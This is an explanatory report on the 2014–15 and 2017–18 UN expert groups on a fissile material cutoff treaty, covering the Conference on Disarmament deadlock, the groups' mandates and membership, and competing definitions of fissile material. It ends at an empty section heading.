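# UN expert groups on a fissile material cutoff treaty, 2014–2018, and whether they brought it closer

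## What is a fissile material cutoff treaty, and what has blocked it?

A fissile material cutoff treaty is a proposed international agreement that would ban producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. A few governments and private experts have drafted versions, but governments have never negotiated one. Negotiations are the responsibility of the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member forum in Geneva where every decision needs the agreement of all members. The Conference agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995 but has produced no treaty text since. The UN General Assembly set up two expert groups, one for 2014–15 and one for 2017–18, each with experts from 25 states, to do preparatory work outside the Conference without negotiating.

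### How states make weapon material

Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. States disagree about exactly which materials a treaty should define as fissile, but two matter most, and each is produced in a different way.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. In a modern plant, centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed, the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and each machine passes a slightly richer stream to the next. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent. Uranium counts as highly enriched once uranium-235 (or uranium-233, an isotope that reactors can produce) makes up 20 per cent of it, and weapon designers usually want around 90. Most of the separation work needed to reach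 90 per cent goes into reaching 20.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, and it comes out mixed into used fuel that is dangerously radioactive. Reprocessing plants dissolve the fuel and extract the plutonium chemically. Bomb-makers cannot use the plutonium until it has been separated in this way.

Stopping both processes would limit how many weapons a state can build, but would not by itself shrink its arsenal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as the rough amount needed for one device, allowing for losses in manufacture. On that figure, a state with 400 kilograms of separated plutonium has enough for about 50 weapons, and a reactor and reprocessing line that produce 40 kilograms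 a year add enough for five more each year. If the state shut the line, the total would stay at about 50. Skilled designers can use less material per weapon, so the real limit is higher. The state could keep making warheads from material it already holds until it reached the limit. It could also keep enriching uranium for power stations or submarine reactors, since the ban would cover only production for explosives.

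Most countries already live under such a ban. Every member of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty except China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States has promised not to build nuclear weapons. Those that made this promise accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A cutoff treaty would mainly bind the other five and the four nuclear-armed states outside that regime: India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. According to *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, a treaty history by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a cutoff would have little value unless all or most of the nine took part.

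Some of the nine would have to change very little. As of the mid-2020s, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France had declared that they no longer made fissile material for weapons. China had never declared a halt, but outside analysts generally believe that it stopped around 1990. Its newer fast reactors could make weapon-grade plutonium. India, Pakistan and North Korea were still producing, and Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, may have been. *Fissile Material Treaty*, by the analyst Tariq Rauf, gave much the same list in 1999, with India and Pakistan apparently building up stocks and the positions of China and Israel unclear. The main addition since then is North Korea.

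### The 1993 resolution and the Shannon mandate

The United States had proposed an inspected cutoff as early as 1964, but it became an active diplomatic project only in September 1993, when President Bill Clinton asked the UN General Assembly for a worldwide convention. On 16 December, the UN General Assembly (1993) adopted resolution 48/75 L, which recommended negotiating a "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable" treaty and asked the IAEA to help examine how inspectors might verify it. The Conference's later mandates reused that description of the treaty. According to Rebecca Johnson (1998) in *FMT*, an account of the Geneva talks for the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the resolution won consensus because it left out stockpiling. Earlier resolutions had referred to "production and stockpiling", and a handful of states had opposed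 them year after year.

The Assembly had said that the talks belonged in "the most appropriate international forum", without naming one. In January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament asked Gerald Shannon, the Canadian ambassador, to find out what its members would accept. By the middle of that year they had agreed that the Conference was the right place, but they did not agree on the wording of a mandate until March 1995.

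Shannon (1995), in *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations*, got around the problem by putting both a mandate and a separate understanding into one document, CD/1299. The mandate repeats the formula of the 1993 resolution and does not mention existing stocks, the fissile material that states produced before a treaty takes effect. Below it, Shannon recorded an understanding that the mandate "does not preclude any delegation" from raising past production, or the management of the material, once talks began. States that wanted to ban only new production could cite the mandate, while those that wanted stocks included could cite the understanding. Johnson called this clever drafting that fudged the disagreement. Rauf was harsher, calling the mandate weak and incomplete, though also the most that anyone could have got at the time. Both judgements seem right, since the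 ambiguity made agreement possible but left the hardest question to the negotiators.

Shannon reported that negotiations could begin, but they did not. Johnson attributed the next three years of delay to the issue of fissile material stocks and to a demand, led by India, for parallel talks on a timetable for nuclear disarmament, which the five nuclear powers of the Non-Proliferation Treaty refused to take seriously.

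### How one member can stop the work

Rule 18 of the Conference on Disarmament's rules of procedure requires it to conduct its work, as well as adopt its decisions, by consensus. The words about work matter as much as the words about decisions, because a negotiating mandate is only one of the things that members have to agree on. Before delegates can discuss the first article of a treaty, all 65 have to accept:

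1. a programme of work, the plan for that year's session, which creates a negotiating body and gives it a mandate;
2. a chair for that body;
3. a timetable of meetings;
4. the same things again the next year, because the programme covers one session only.

If the negotiators ever finished, the treaty text would need consensus too.

The president presents a draft and, instead of calling a vote, asks whether any delegation objects. Silence counts as agreement, so a government can let through a decision it dislikes. A single objection stops the draft, and the objector does not have to oppose the treaty, or even the draft as a whole. A delegation can say that it is still waiting for instructions from its government, or that the paragraph on the timetable needs further review. If it keeps objecting until the session closes, the programme lapses and delegations start again in January.

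Members saw the danger of having to restart every year. In May 2009, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Programmes of work and nuclear tests*, the Japanese ambassador said that nobody could realistically finish a treaty in one session and suggested carrying the programme over from year to year until negotiators were done. He acknowledged that this would itself require a consensus decision.

### Two meetings in 1998

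The Conference has opened a committee to negotiate the treaty only once. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, both came under heavy American pressure to offer something in return, an effect of the tests that Johnson called paradoxical. India dropped its demand for simultaneous disarmament talks, and Pakistan announced on 30 July that it would accept a committee based on the Shannon mandate. Israel, which feared pressure to open its Dimona reactor to inspectors, took longer, but eventually chose not to object to the talks while reserving its position on any outcome.

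On 11 August the Conference on Disarmament adopted its *Decision on the establishment of an ad hoc committee under item 1* (1998), which created a committee to negotiate the treaty. Members did not agree on a chair, Mark Moher of Canada, until 20 August. They also argued about the committee's name, since the word "cut-off" suggested that the treaty would exclude existing stocks. The committee met twice between 27 August and 1 September for what a United Nations press release (1998) described as "a general exchange of views". Its mandate expired when the session ended on 9 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *CD Convenes Committee to Work on Fissile Cutoff*. The committee had recommended that the Conference revive it in 1999. By early February, according to the Acronym Institute, there was still no consensus to do so, and the Conference never reconvened it.

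Several states raised obstacles over the following decade. According to NTI's chronology, China and Russia insisted until August 2003 that any cutoff talks run alongside talks on weapons in outer space. In 2004 the United States, under President George W. Bush, declared that nobody could effectively verify a cutoff, contradicting the 1993 formula, and in 2006 it tabled a draft treaty with no verification provisions. In 2007 a compromise programme of work came close to adoption, but China, Iran and Pakistan withheld their support. Kile's chapter in the 2018 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Developments in multilateral nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation*, attributed the long failure to adopt programmes of work primarily to Pakistan's reservations, an explanation that fits the years after 2009 much better than the years before.

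### The programme of work of May 2009

In April 2009 President Barack Obama reversed the American position and called for a verifiable cutoff. Idriss Jazaïry of Algeria, who held the Conference's rotating presidency, had been consulting members on a draft package, and he presented it for adoption on 29 May. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final record of the one thousand one hundred and thirty-ninth plenary meeting* (2009) shows that consensus for it was weak. Iran's ambassador said he had received no instructions to support the draft. Morocco's ambassador complained that the presidency had ignored his requests for a meeting and criticised the draft as unbalanced, but said he would not block it. North Korea, which had tested a nuclear device that same week, supported it. Jazaïry asked for objections, saw none, and declared the draft adopted.

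The Conference on Disarmament's *Decision for the establishment of a Programme of Work* (2009), numbered CD/1864, provided for four working groups. One was to negotiate a cutoff treaty on the basis of the Shannon mandate. The other three, on nuclear disarmament, weapons in space, and guarantees to states without nuclear weapons, would only hold discussions. Each group had to report before the end of the current session, which left less than four months.

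India asked for the floor immediately after the adoption. In its own text of the statement, India (2009) said that the treaty would cover future production, that it would accept no obligations that harmed its national security, and that the Conference must stick strictly to consensus so that members could be sure of protecting their security interests. This is the standard defence of the consensus rule, and a serious one, because states with nuclear weapons are unlikely to negotiate about them in a body that can outvote them. Later in the same meeting, Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, welcomed the programme and called a treaty covering stocks a "sine qua non" for ending the arms race. The two countries had therefore joined the same consensus with opposite views of what they would negotiate, which the Shannon mandate allowed.

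The programme did not name chairs or set dates, so the Conference needed a further decision on both. By 6 August, Caroline Millar of Australia, then its president, had a draft ready. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft decision on the implementation of CD/1864 for the 2009 session* (2009) proposed Jürg Streuli of Switzerland as chair of the fissile material group and scheduled three afternoon meetings for the group before the Conference began writing its annual report. The draft did not address the content of a treaty.

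The next day Millar asked whether anyone would object. Akram replied that his capital was still reviewing the papers and that Pakistan was not yet ready to join the consensus, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Postpones Decision on Implementation of Its Programme of Work* (2009). On Monday 10 August Pakistan asked to reopen the text. In UN Geneva's (2009) account, Japan observed that the Conference could not carry out its own consensus decision. The British ambassador complained that Pakistan was obstructing a practical matter after everyone had already made the policy decision to negotiate. Akram answered that every state had to work for its own security interests under the consensus rule.

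Pakistan's amendment became public on 27 August. The draft already said that the Conference would "aim at ensuring a general balance in the consideration of all agenda items". Pakistan wanted it to say that the Conference "will ensure, without discrimination, balanced outcomes", particularly on the four main subjects. Reaching Critical Will's *Collective ownership, collective ambitions* reports that China's ambassador called this a "tiny issue" and urged everyone to start work. But the change was arguably significant. No chair can guarantee how four sets of talks will turn out, and a promise of balanced outcomes would have given any member grounds to hold up the fissile material group until the other three caught up. Akram argued that procedure and substance cannot be separated, so consensus must govern both, and rule 18 supported him.

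Informal consultations that afternoon failed. According to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Closes 2009 Substantive Session* (2009), members did not reach consensus on any of the proposals for carrying out the programme, and the negotiating group had not met by the time the session closed on 18 September. The programme lapsed when the session ended.

Pakistan has been the main open objector ever since. It argues that a ban on new production alone would "freeze the asymmetries" between its own stock of weapon material and India's larger one, an objection UN Geneva (2009) had already reported that June. When the General Assembly urged the Conference in 2010 to start negotiating, 179 states voted in favour, Pakistan alone voted against, and North Korea and Syria abstained. But in February 2013, NTI notes, Egypt joined Pakistan in Geneva in blocking a draft programme that would only have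 had members "begin substantive work towards" a treaty.

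## Why did the UN turn to expert groups, and what were they allowed to do?

By late 2012 the UN General Assembly had adopted ten resolutions on a cutoff treaty, the first in 1993. None could make the Conference on Disarmament begin negotiations, because the Assembly can only recommend and the Conference sets its own agenda. That December, the Assembly voted for a Canadian proposal to create the first of the two expert groups.

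### Why Canada settled for experts

Canada had first tried to loosen the Conference's rules. In June 2012 its delegation suggested that members stop requiring consensus on procedural matters, according to *Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2013), a literature review written by the British-American think tank BASIC and paid for by Canada's foreign ministry. That change would itself have needed consensus.

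The other option was to negotiate the treaty outside the Conference. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, had warned in July 2011 that the Assembly might need to step in. The Assembly could have negotiated a treaty itself or called a special UN conference, as it had for the arms trade. Willing governments could also have negotiated outside the UN, as they had to ban landmines. Andrea Berger, an analyst whose work BASIC reviewed, thought that with any of these approaches, either the key states would stay away or the setting would be too open for producers of military material to talk frankly. Pakistan, China and Russia had already strongly opposed any such move, and a cutoff without them would miss much of its purpose.

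An expert group was a much smaller step. Guillermo Rishchynski of Canada introduced the proposal in November 2012 in the First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly votes. According to the United Nations' *Persistent Divisions in First Committee Lock Voting Machine in Familiar Pattern* (2012), he said that negotiations should take place in the Conference if possible, and that the group was a way to make progress only while the deadlock lasted. Elissa Golberg, the Canadian official who later chaired the group, told the First Committee in October 2015 that states had hoped experts could "refine the parameters of the discussion and, ideally, encourage forward momentum", according to the United Nations record of her speech.

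The small format probably also helped with the nuclear powers. The day the Assembly approved Canada's group, it also created a working group on nuclear disarmament open to all UN members. The United Nations' *General Assembly, in Wake of High-Stakes Debate in First Committee* (2012) records that France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted against the open group. None of them voted against Canada's group.

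### Drafts and meetings that already existed

At least two complete drafts of the treaty were available by 2012, and they took very different approaches. The treaty had not been held up by a lack of technical work.

In 2006 the United States tabled its own draft treaty, document CD/1777. The draft used a fairly conventional definition of producing fissile material: separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, or enriching uranium to 20 per cent or more. It exempted plutonium made up mostly of plutonium-238, which gives off too much heat to be practical in a weapon. It did not provide for international verification, so each government would have had to judge the others' compliance for itself. Christopher Ford, a former American special representative for non-proliferation, later defended leaving out inspections, at least at first. As BASIC summarises his case, he thought that nobody could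 verify a cutoff effectively and that inspections might spread knowledge of how to make weapon material. The United States has since withdrawn the draft.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts from states with and without nuclear weapons, published its own draft treaty in September 2009, with an explanation of each article. All parties would accept IAEA safeguards, and inspectors would monitor every enrichment and reprocessing plant, along with any fissile material those plants made after the treaty took effect. As a compromise on existing stocks, states would not have to eliminate them at once, but would declare how much they held for civilian use, for weapons and for other military purposes, and would report any reductions. The draft also included terms for settling disputes and for withdrawal. According to BASIC, nuclear-armed states were not comfortable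 with that much transparency, which suggests that better drafting alone would not have won them over.

Governments had also begun to discuss the technical questions among themselves. Australia and Japan held three expert meetings in Geneva in 2011, each lasting three days. The February meeting dealt with definitions, and the other two, in March and from 30 May, dealt with verification. All three were side events to the Conference, so they did not need its consent. At the February meeting, which the Australian ambassador Peter Woolcott chaired, experts put forward four broad ways to define fissile material and its production:

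| Option | Uranium counts from | Plutonium counts when |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | 90 per cent enrichment | it is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239 |
| Higher thresholds | 40 per cent enrichment | it is more than 70 per cent plutonium-239 |
| Direct-use material | 20 per cent enrichment | a plant separates it from used fuel |
| Broadest | any enrichment above the natural 0.7 per cent | it forms inside a reactor |

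Under the narrowest definition of fissile material, uranium enriched to 85 per cent would not count, so a state could keep making it. Under the broadest, every ordinary uranium-fuelled power station would be a production facility.

Germany and the Netherlands led further meetings in 2012. All this work lacked the participation of the governments whose agreement was most in doubt. China and Pakistan had both refused to attend the February 2011 meeting, Pakistan because it thought such meetings undermined the Conference and China because other key states were missing. A UN group could help secure such participation in a way that another private draft or side event could not. China abstained when the Assembly created each of the two groups, but it sent an expert to both.

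### The mandate of 2012

In resolution 67/53, *Treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* (2013), the UN General Assembly gave the experts the task of making recommendations on "possible aspects that could contribute to but not negotiate" a treaty. They could compare definitions, work through what each would mean for inspectors, and suggest ways to handle disagreements, but they could not bargain over a text or commit their governments to one. They also had to base their work on the Shannon mandate, which left them free to discuss existing stocks of fissile material.

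The ban on negotiating won at least some support. The United Arab Emirates told the First Committee that it had voted for the group particularly because the experts would only make recommendations and would support the Conference rather than replace it.

The group also had to operate by consensus, the rule that had stopped the Conference. In principle, any of the 25 experts could have blocked the report, but it is much easier to agree on a description of a dispute than on its solution. The report they eventually adopted, the UN General Assembly's *Group of Governmental Experts to make recommendations on possible aspects* (2015), recorded disagreements by writing that "most", "many", "some" or "few" experts held a view. An expert who wanted existing stocks in the treaty and one who wanted them out could both accept a paragraph that set out the two positions. Golberg said that because the group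 was not negotiating, it "did not have to reconcile the various perspectives" on each issue.

The report does not name the states behind each position, so readers cannot tell whether "a few experts" came from countries with no nuclear industry or from countries with large arsenals. That would often be the most important thing for a future negotiator to know.

Under another clause, the work was to be "without prejudice to national positions in future negotiations". An Indian expert could therefore help analyse how a treaty might cover existing stocks, and India could still refuse to discuss the subject once negotiations began. This presumably made the discussions franker, but it also meant that any agreement among the experts would not bind their governments.

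The Assembly also provided for the group to end early. If the Conference agreed on and "implement[ed]" a programme of work that included negotiating the treaty, the experts would stop and the Secretary-General would pass their work to the Conference. Agreement alone, which the Conference had reached in May 2009 without carrying out the programme, would not be enough. The clause also answered the charge that Canada was building a rival to the Conference, since any member that disliked the group could help to shut it down by letting negotiations start.

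### Who objected in 2012

The full Assembly adopted resolution 67/53 on 3 December 2012 by 166 votes to 1, with 21 abstentions. Only Pakistan voted against. China, Israel, North Korea and Iran abstained, as did Egypt and many other Arab states.

States also voted separately on the paragraph creating the group, which received somewhat weaker support. The vote was 156 to 3, with 27 abstentions. Iran and Syria joined Pakistan in opposing the paragraph. Russia abstained, although it supported the resolution as a whole. Its delegate had told the First Committee that such a group would not help to solve the problem.

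Pakistan's delegate called the group "ill-advised" and said that changing the format or forum would not help. North Korea blamed the stalemate on a lack of political will to treat all the core disarmament issues equally. China abstained mainly because the text did not name the Conference as the only possible place for negotiations. India voted in favour but insisted that experts must not replace the Conference as negotiators.

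Some states also objected to who could take part. Cuba said that the subject concerned every state and that expert groups with limited membership should be the exception. Ecuador likewise objected to "exclusive treatment by some States". Egypt, which had asked for an explicit reference to stockpiles in the operative part of the resolution, abstained partly because it was dissatisfied with the text and partly because the text did not reserve the work for the Conference. Brazil voted for the resolution but said that a treaty would count as a step towards disarmament only if it dealt with existing stocks.

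These statements show that an expert group could do little about some of the opposition. Canada could address the worry about a rival forum through careful drafting, and it could let more states take part, but settling the dispute over stocks in a resolution would have lost it states on one side or the other.

### The mandate of 2016

The first group finished in April 2015, but the Conference still did not negotiate. In October 2016 Canada proposed another group, this time with Germany and the Netherlands. Speaking for the three countries, Rosemary McCarney argued for making progress now because negotiations would be long and difficult. She also promised that the group would not duplicate the earlier one, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Sends 22 Texts to General Assembly*.

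The UN General Assembly's *Treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* (2017), resolution 71/259, named the new body the High-Level Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Expert Preparatory Group and gave it the somewhat more ambitious task of recommending "substantial elements" of a future treaty. It also dropped the phrase "but not negotiate" from the earlier mandate. The new group was supposed to get closer to what the treaty's provisions could contain, whereas the 2014–15 experts could list matters that a treaty might have to address.

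The change was smaller than the new language suggests. A footnote placed the preparatory group under the usual rules for UN groups of governmental experts. The group still worked by consensus, without prejudice to national positions and on the basis of the Shannon mandate, and the clause about ending early remained. Although the group was called "preparatory", no negotiation had been scheduled for it to prepare.

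The sponsors responded to the complaint about exclusivity by requiring the chair to hold two informal two-day meetings in New York, open to all UN members, and pass on their views to the experts. At the 2017 meeting, states would discuss the earlier group's report. At the 2018 meeting, the chair would report in a personal capacity on the preparatory group's work. Pakistan or Israel could therefore comment without joining the group, though neither could use the meetings to block its report.

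| | 2014–15 expert group | 2017–18 preparatory group |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "possible aspects" that could contribute to a treaty | "substantial elements" of a treaty |
| Decisions | consensus | consensus |
| Meetings in Geneva | four sessions, eight weeks in all | two sessions, four weeks in all |
| Open meetings in New York | none required | two, four days in all |
| Chair | Elissa Golberg, Canada | Heidi Hulan, Canada |
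| Assembly vote (for, against, abstaining) | 166–1–21 | 158–2–9 |

The First Committee approved the proposal on 27 October by 177 votes to 1, with 10 abstentions. The full Assembly approved it on 23 December, with fewer states voting. Pakistan and Italy voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Concludes Main Part of Seventy-first Session*. Italy's vote may well have been a mistake, since it had not opposed the text in committee. Burundi, China, Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria abstained.

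Most of the Arab states that had abstained in 2012 no longer did. Morocco, which had doubted in 2012 that an expert group was the right format, voted in favour in committee but asked for discussions that covered stockpiles and were open to all states. Russia and Cuba, which had both voted for the resolution as a whole in 2012, now abstained on it. Cuba did so because it thought a treaty would be insufficient unless it also dealt with stockpiles.

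The sponsors chose not to try bypassing the Conference on Disarmament, although the General Assembly could have done so. On the same October afternoon, the First Committee also approved a conference to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons, by 123 votes to 38 with 16 abstentions. That conference would follow the General Assembly's rules of procedure unless it decided otherwise, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *UN First Committee passes resolutions to advance nuclear disarmament and FMCT* (2016), and those rules allow decisions by vote. But the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom opposed the proposed ban, and Russia's delegate said that the nuclear powers would not take part. Supporters of a ban could still value a treaty among states without nuclear weapons as a statement of principle. A cutoff treaty limited to those states would be much less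 useful, because nearly all of them have already promised not to make nuclear weapons.

### Who sat in the groups

The Secretary-General chose the states, and each government chose its own expert. For the earlier group, the UN asked all members for their views in January 2013. That October, Ban invited 25 governments to nominate an expert each, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to make recommendations on possible aspects*. The resolution required "equitable geographical representation", and the Secretary-General also had reason to seek a range of opinions. Golberg called the group unusually large for this kind of body.

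Eighteen states sat in both groups:

- Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Mexico and the United States
- France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and the United Kingdom
- Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea
- Egypt and South Africa

The other seven members in 2014–15 were the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Ukraine. In 2017 their places went to Algeria, Colombia, Estonia, Morocco, Poland, Senegal and Sweden, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *High-Level Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) Expert Preparatory Group* (2017).

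Six of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in both groups: China, France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India's presence was valuable because it was still producing material for weapons. Pakistan, Israel and North Korea were in neither group. Because the experts did not need the agreement of Pakistan, the main open objector in the Conference, they were more likely to produce a report, but their consensus was a poor guide to what would happen in Geneva.

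Of the 25 states in the 2014–15 group, 22 sent diplomats or foreign ministry officials as their experts. Several were serving ambassadors to the Conference on Disarmament, including Woolcott, who had chaired the Australian–Japanese meeting on definitions. The exceptions were the Czech Republic and Kazakhstan, which sent officials from their nuclear regulators, and Finland, which nominated Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards who was then at Harvard. Many of the diplomats had long experience of disarmament, and some may have had scientific training, but few worked on nuclear material day to day.

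The group could seek outside help. Pavel Podvig and Mark Finaud of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research gave technical advice, and the experts asked for briefings from the IAEA and from the bodies that oversee the bans on chemical weapons and nuclear tests. The group adopted its report on 2 April 2015, according to *The Group of Governmental Experts completed its mandate*, a notice by the Czech nuclear regulator, SÚJB.

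Diplomats were a sensible choice for learning what governments might accept, but they were less suited to difficult inspection questions, such as how to check a sensitive plant without exposing military or commercial secrets. Golberg acknowledged in her October 2015 speech that on such problems the group "probably had too little time, or was insufficiently specialized".

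## Which material would a treaty cover?

No international agreement defines "fissile material", so the 2014–15 experts began by comparing four definitions. They then examined states' existing stocks to see how much a treaty might cover. They agreed that highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium are central to any definition, and that a treaty must ban new production for weapons. They recorded their differences on most other questions.

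The definition matters because enrichment and reprocessing plants work in much the same way whether the product is for a weapon, a submarine or a power station. Podvig (2016), in *Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty: Elements of the Emerging Consensus*, concluded that a ban on production for weapons would in practice oblige states to declare all the fissile material they produce or acquire, so that inspectors could check that none of it went into weapons. A treaty that "covers" a material would therefore require states to declare new production of it and accept checks, but would still allow them to make it for non-weapons purposes.

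### How the experts counted opinions

The group attributed views to "most", "many", "some" or "few" experts without naming their countries. In a footnote to the UN General Assembly report, the experts explained that they wanted to convey the detail of their discussions, but they did not attach numbers to the words. "Some" could mean four of the 25 or ten, and a disagreement between "some experts" and "other experts" could be an even split or a lopsided one. Where "many experts" favoured something, readers cannot tell whether the rest objected or did not speak. The wording also gives every expert the same weight, although a cutoff could survive without Hungary but would lose much of its point without Russia.

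Signed statements fill some of the gap. Before the group met, the United Nations (2013) published replies from 37 states and the European Union, including 20 of the 25 states that later sat in the group. Russia was not among them, but its expert may well have been one of the "few" who, according to the group's report, wanted to limit the treaty to uranium enriched to at least 90 per cent and plutonium that is more than 95 per cent plutonium-239. Podvig (2016), in *Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty: Definitions, Verification, and Scope*, a paper that began as a briefing for the group, infers the same two thresholds from Russia's positions on the treaty. If the Russian expert was one of the few, the report's smallest category includes the country with the world's largest stock of weapon plutonium.

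### The four definitions

The options resemble those from Woolcott's 2011 meeting, except that the plutonium threshold in the narrowest option is 95 per cent instead of 90, and one option leaves its numbers for negotiators to fill in.

| Definition | Uranium counts from | Plutonium counts when | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special fissionable material (IAEA statute) | any enrichment above the natural level | it contains plutonium-239, even inside used fuel | "some" |
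| Unirradiated direct-use material | 20 per cent | a plant has separated it from used fuel, unless it is at least 80 per cent plutonium-238 | "some" |
| Weapons-grade material | 90 per cent | it is more than 95 per cent plutonium-239 | "a few" |
| Composition to be negotiated | left open | left open | "a few" |

The term "special fissionable material" comes from the IAEA's founding statute. Supporters argued that states already understood it and that using it would give inspectors the fullest picture of a country's activities. Critics objected to the cost of monitoring large amounts of material that nobody can use directly in a weapon. Ordinary power-station fuel, for example, is enriched to less than about 6 per cent, the level below which uranium cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Supporters replied that inspectors would not have to monitor all the material equally closely.

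The experts also disagreed about fairness. Podvig points out that this definition would in effect extend to every party the safeguards that states without nuclear weapons already accept. Some experts wanted the treaty to correct what they saw as an unfair division of that burden under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Others denied that the division was unfair, or thought that a treaty designed to correct older treaties would itself discriminate.

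The IAEA uses "direct-use material" for material that can go into a weapon without further enrichment or more time in a reactor. "Unirradiated" means free of most of the highly radioactive waste in used fuel. Supporters said this definition best matched what weapon-makers need. Some experts found it too broad because it includes civilian plutonium, while others found it too narrow because it excludes used fuel and uranium enriched to just below 20 per cent. Some supporters accepted that limited checks or declarations might be necessary for material it excluded.

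The 20 per cent line is somewhat arbitrary. Podvig traces it to the 1950s, when the United States was supplying research reactors abroad and judged this level a reasonable balance between usefulness in a reactor and usefulness in a bomb. The mass of uranium needed to sustain a chain reaction falls as enrichment rises, with no sudden change at 20 per cent. A sphere surrounded by a reflector, which returns escaping neutrons, must weigh about 400 kilograms at 20 per cent enrichment, 120 kilograms at 40 per cent and 70 kilograms at 60 per cent. A bomb made with 20 per cent uranium is possible in theory but would be impractically heavy.

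The experts who favoured a weapons-grade definition said that no state with a modern arsenal would use lower-grade material, so inspectors should not spend money on it. Most weapons probably use weapons-grade material, but the thresholds partly reflect what was efficient to produce, and lower grades also work. The Hiroshima bomb contained uranium enriched to 80 per cent, and the United States tested a device with lower-grade plutonium in 1962. The US Department of Energy concluded in a 1997 study, which Podvig quotes, that advanced weapon states could make weapons from reactor-grade plutonium that performed much like their existing ones, and that a beginner could rely on a yield of one or a few kilotons.

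Supporters of the weapons-grade definition also said that the IAEA was already checking for diversion in states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it does so only for the plants and material those states have chosen to place under safeguards. According to Podvig's 2016 figures, India had about 240 kilograms of power-reactor plutonium under safeguards and about 5 tonnes outside them.

The few experts who wanted to negotiate a specific isotopic composition expected the result to be close to what weapons contain. They thought the numbers should reflect political and legal considerations as well as technical ones. Many other experts found the proposal imprecise and worried that it would undermine the IAEA's direct-use category. Earlier compromise proposals had mostly set the threshold at 40 to 60 per cent uranium-235 for uranium and 60 to 80 per cent plutonium-239 for plutonium. Podvig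 doubted that these intermediate thresholds differed enough from the weapons-grade option to be worth the complication.

Of the four, the direct-use definition seems the easiest to defend. It includes every grade that weapon-makers are known to have used and leaves out ordinary power-station fuel. Its main drawback is that nuclear-armed states with large civilian plutonium industries would have to open those industries to inspection.

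### Five materials put to the test

The table shows the differences using actual materials. In its last column, the lower thresholds are those of the 2011 option, 40 per cent for uranium and 70 per cent plutonium-239 for plutonium.

| Material | IAEA statute | Direct-use | Weapons-grade | Negotiated composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh power-reactor fuel, about 4 per cent uranium-235 | covered | not covered | not covered | not covered |
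| Uranium at 60 per cent | covered | covered | not covered | covered at the lower thresholds, not near 90 per cent |
| Fresh naval fuel above 90 per cent | covered | covered | covered | almost certainly covered |
| Separated reactor-grade plutonium, about 60 per cent plutonium-239 | covered | covered | not covered | not covered at the lower thresholds |
| American weapon-grade plutonium, about 94 per cent plutonium-239 | covered | covered | not covered | covered unless the line is very high |

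The bottom row follows from the proposed numbers, although it looks like a mistake. While fuel sits in a reactor, some of its plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which makes weapon design harder. Weapon programmes therefore take the fuel out early, and governments grade plutonium by how much plutonium-240 it contains. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) counts plutonium with less than 7 per cent plutonium-240 as weapons-grade. The British limit appears to be 8 per cent. If a batch contains 6 per cent plutonium-240, a typical level for American weapon plutonium, at most 94 per cent of it can be plutonium-239, so the treaty would not cover it even though the United States would call it weapons-grade.

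In 2009 the American government held 81.3 tonnes of plutonium that met its own weapons-grade standard. A large part of it probably falls below the 95 per cent line, though the total does not show how much. A state could also evade a 95 per cent threshold by leaving fuel in the reactor slightly longer, which would produce plutonium that is outside the treaty but still perfectly good for weapons. A threshold of 90 per cent, as in the 2011 version, would cover American and British material but would still leave out plutonium just below it.

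Iran had stockpiled about 440 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium listed in the table by the time of the American attacks of June 2025, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran has already promised not to build nuclear weapons, so its material is subject to other rules. But under a weapons-grade definition, a state without such obligations could freely accumulate the same material, and it would then have done most of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 per cent.

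The choice of definition would also affect countries' naval fuel differently. American and British submarines run on weapon-grade uranium, which all four definitions would probably cover. Russia has used fuel enriched to 21–28, 45 and 90 per cent, and India reportedly makes its own at 30–45 per cent. France uses low-enriched fuel, and China is believed to do the same. A 90 per cent threshold would therefore cover new British and American naval fuel but not India's.

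*A Simple Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* (Podvig, 2025) nevertheless returns to the narrow option, outlining an agreement limited to weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. Podvig argues that it would fit the current positions of some key nuclear states and greatly simplify verification, because most civilian and naval production would fall outside it. Accepting this narrower coverage is reasonable if the alternative is no treaty, but the treaty's value would depend heavily on where negotiators set the threshold for weapons-grade plutonium.

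### Other elements and the meaning of production

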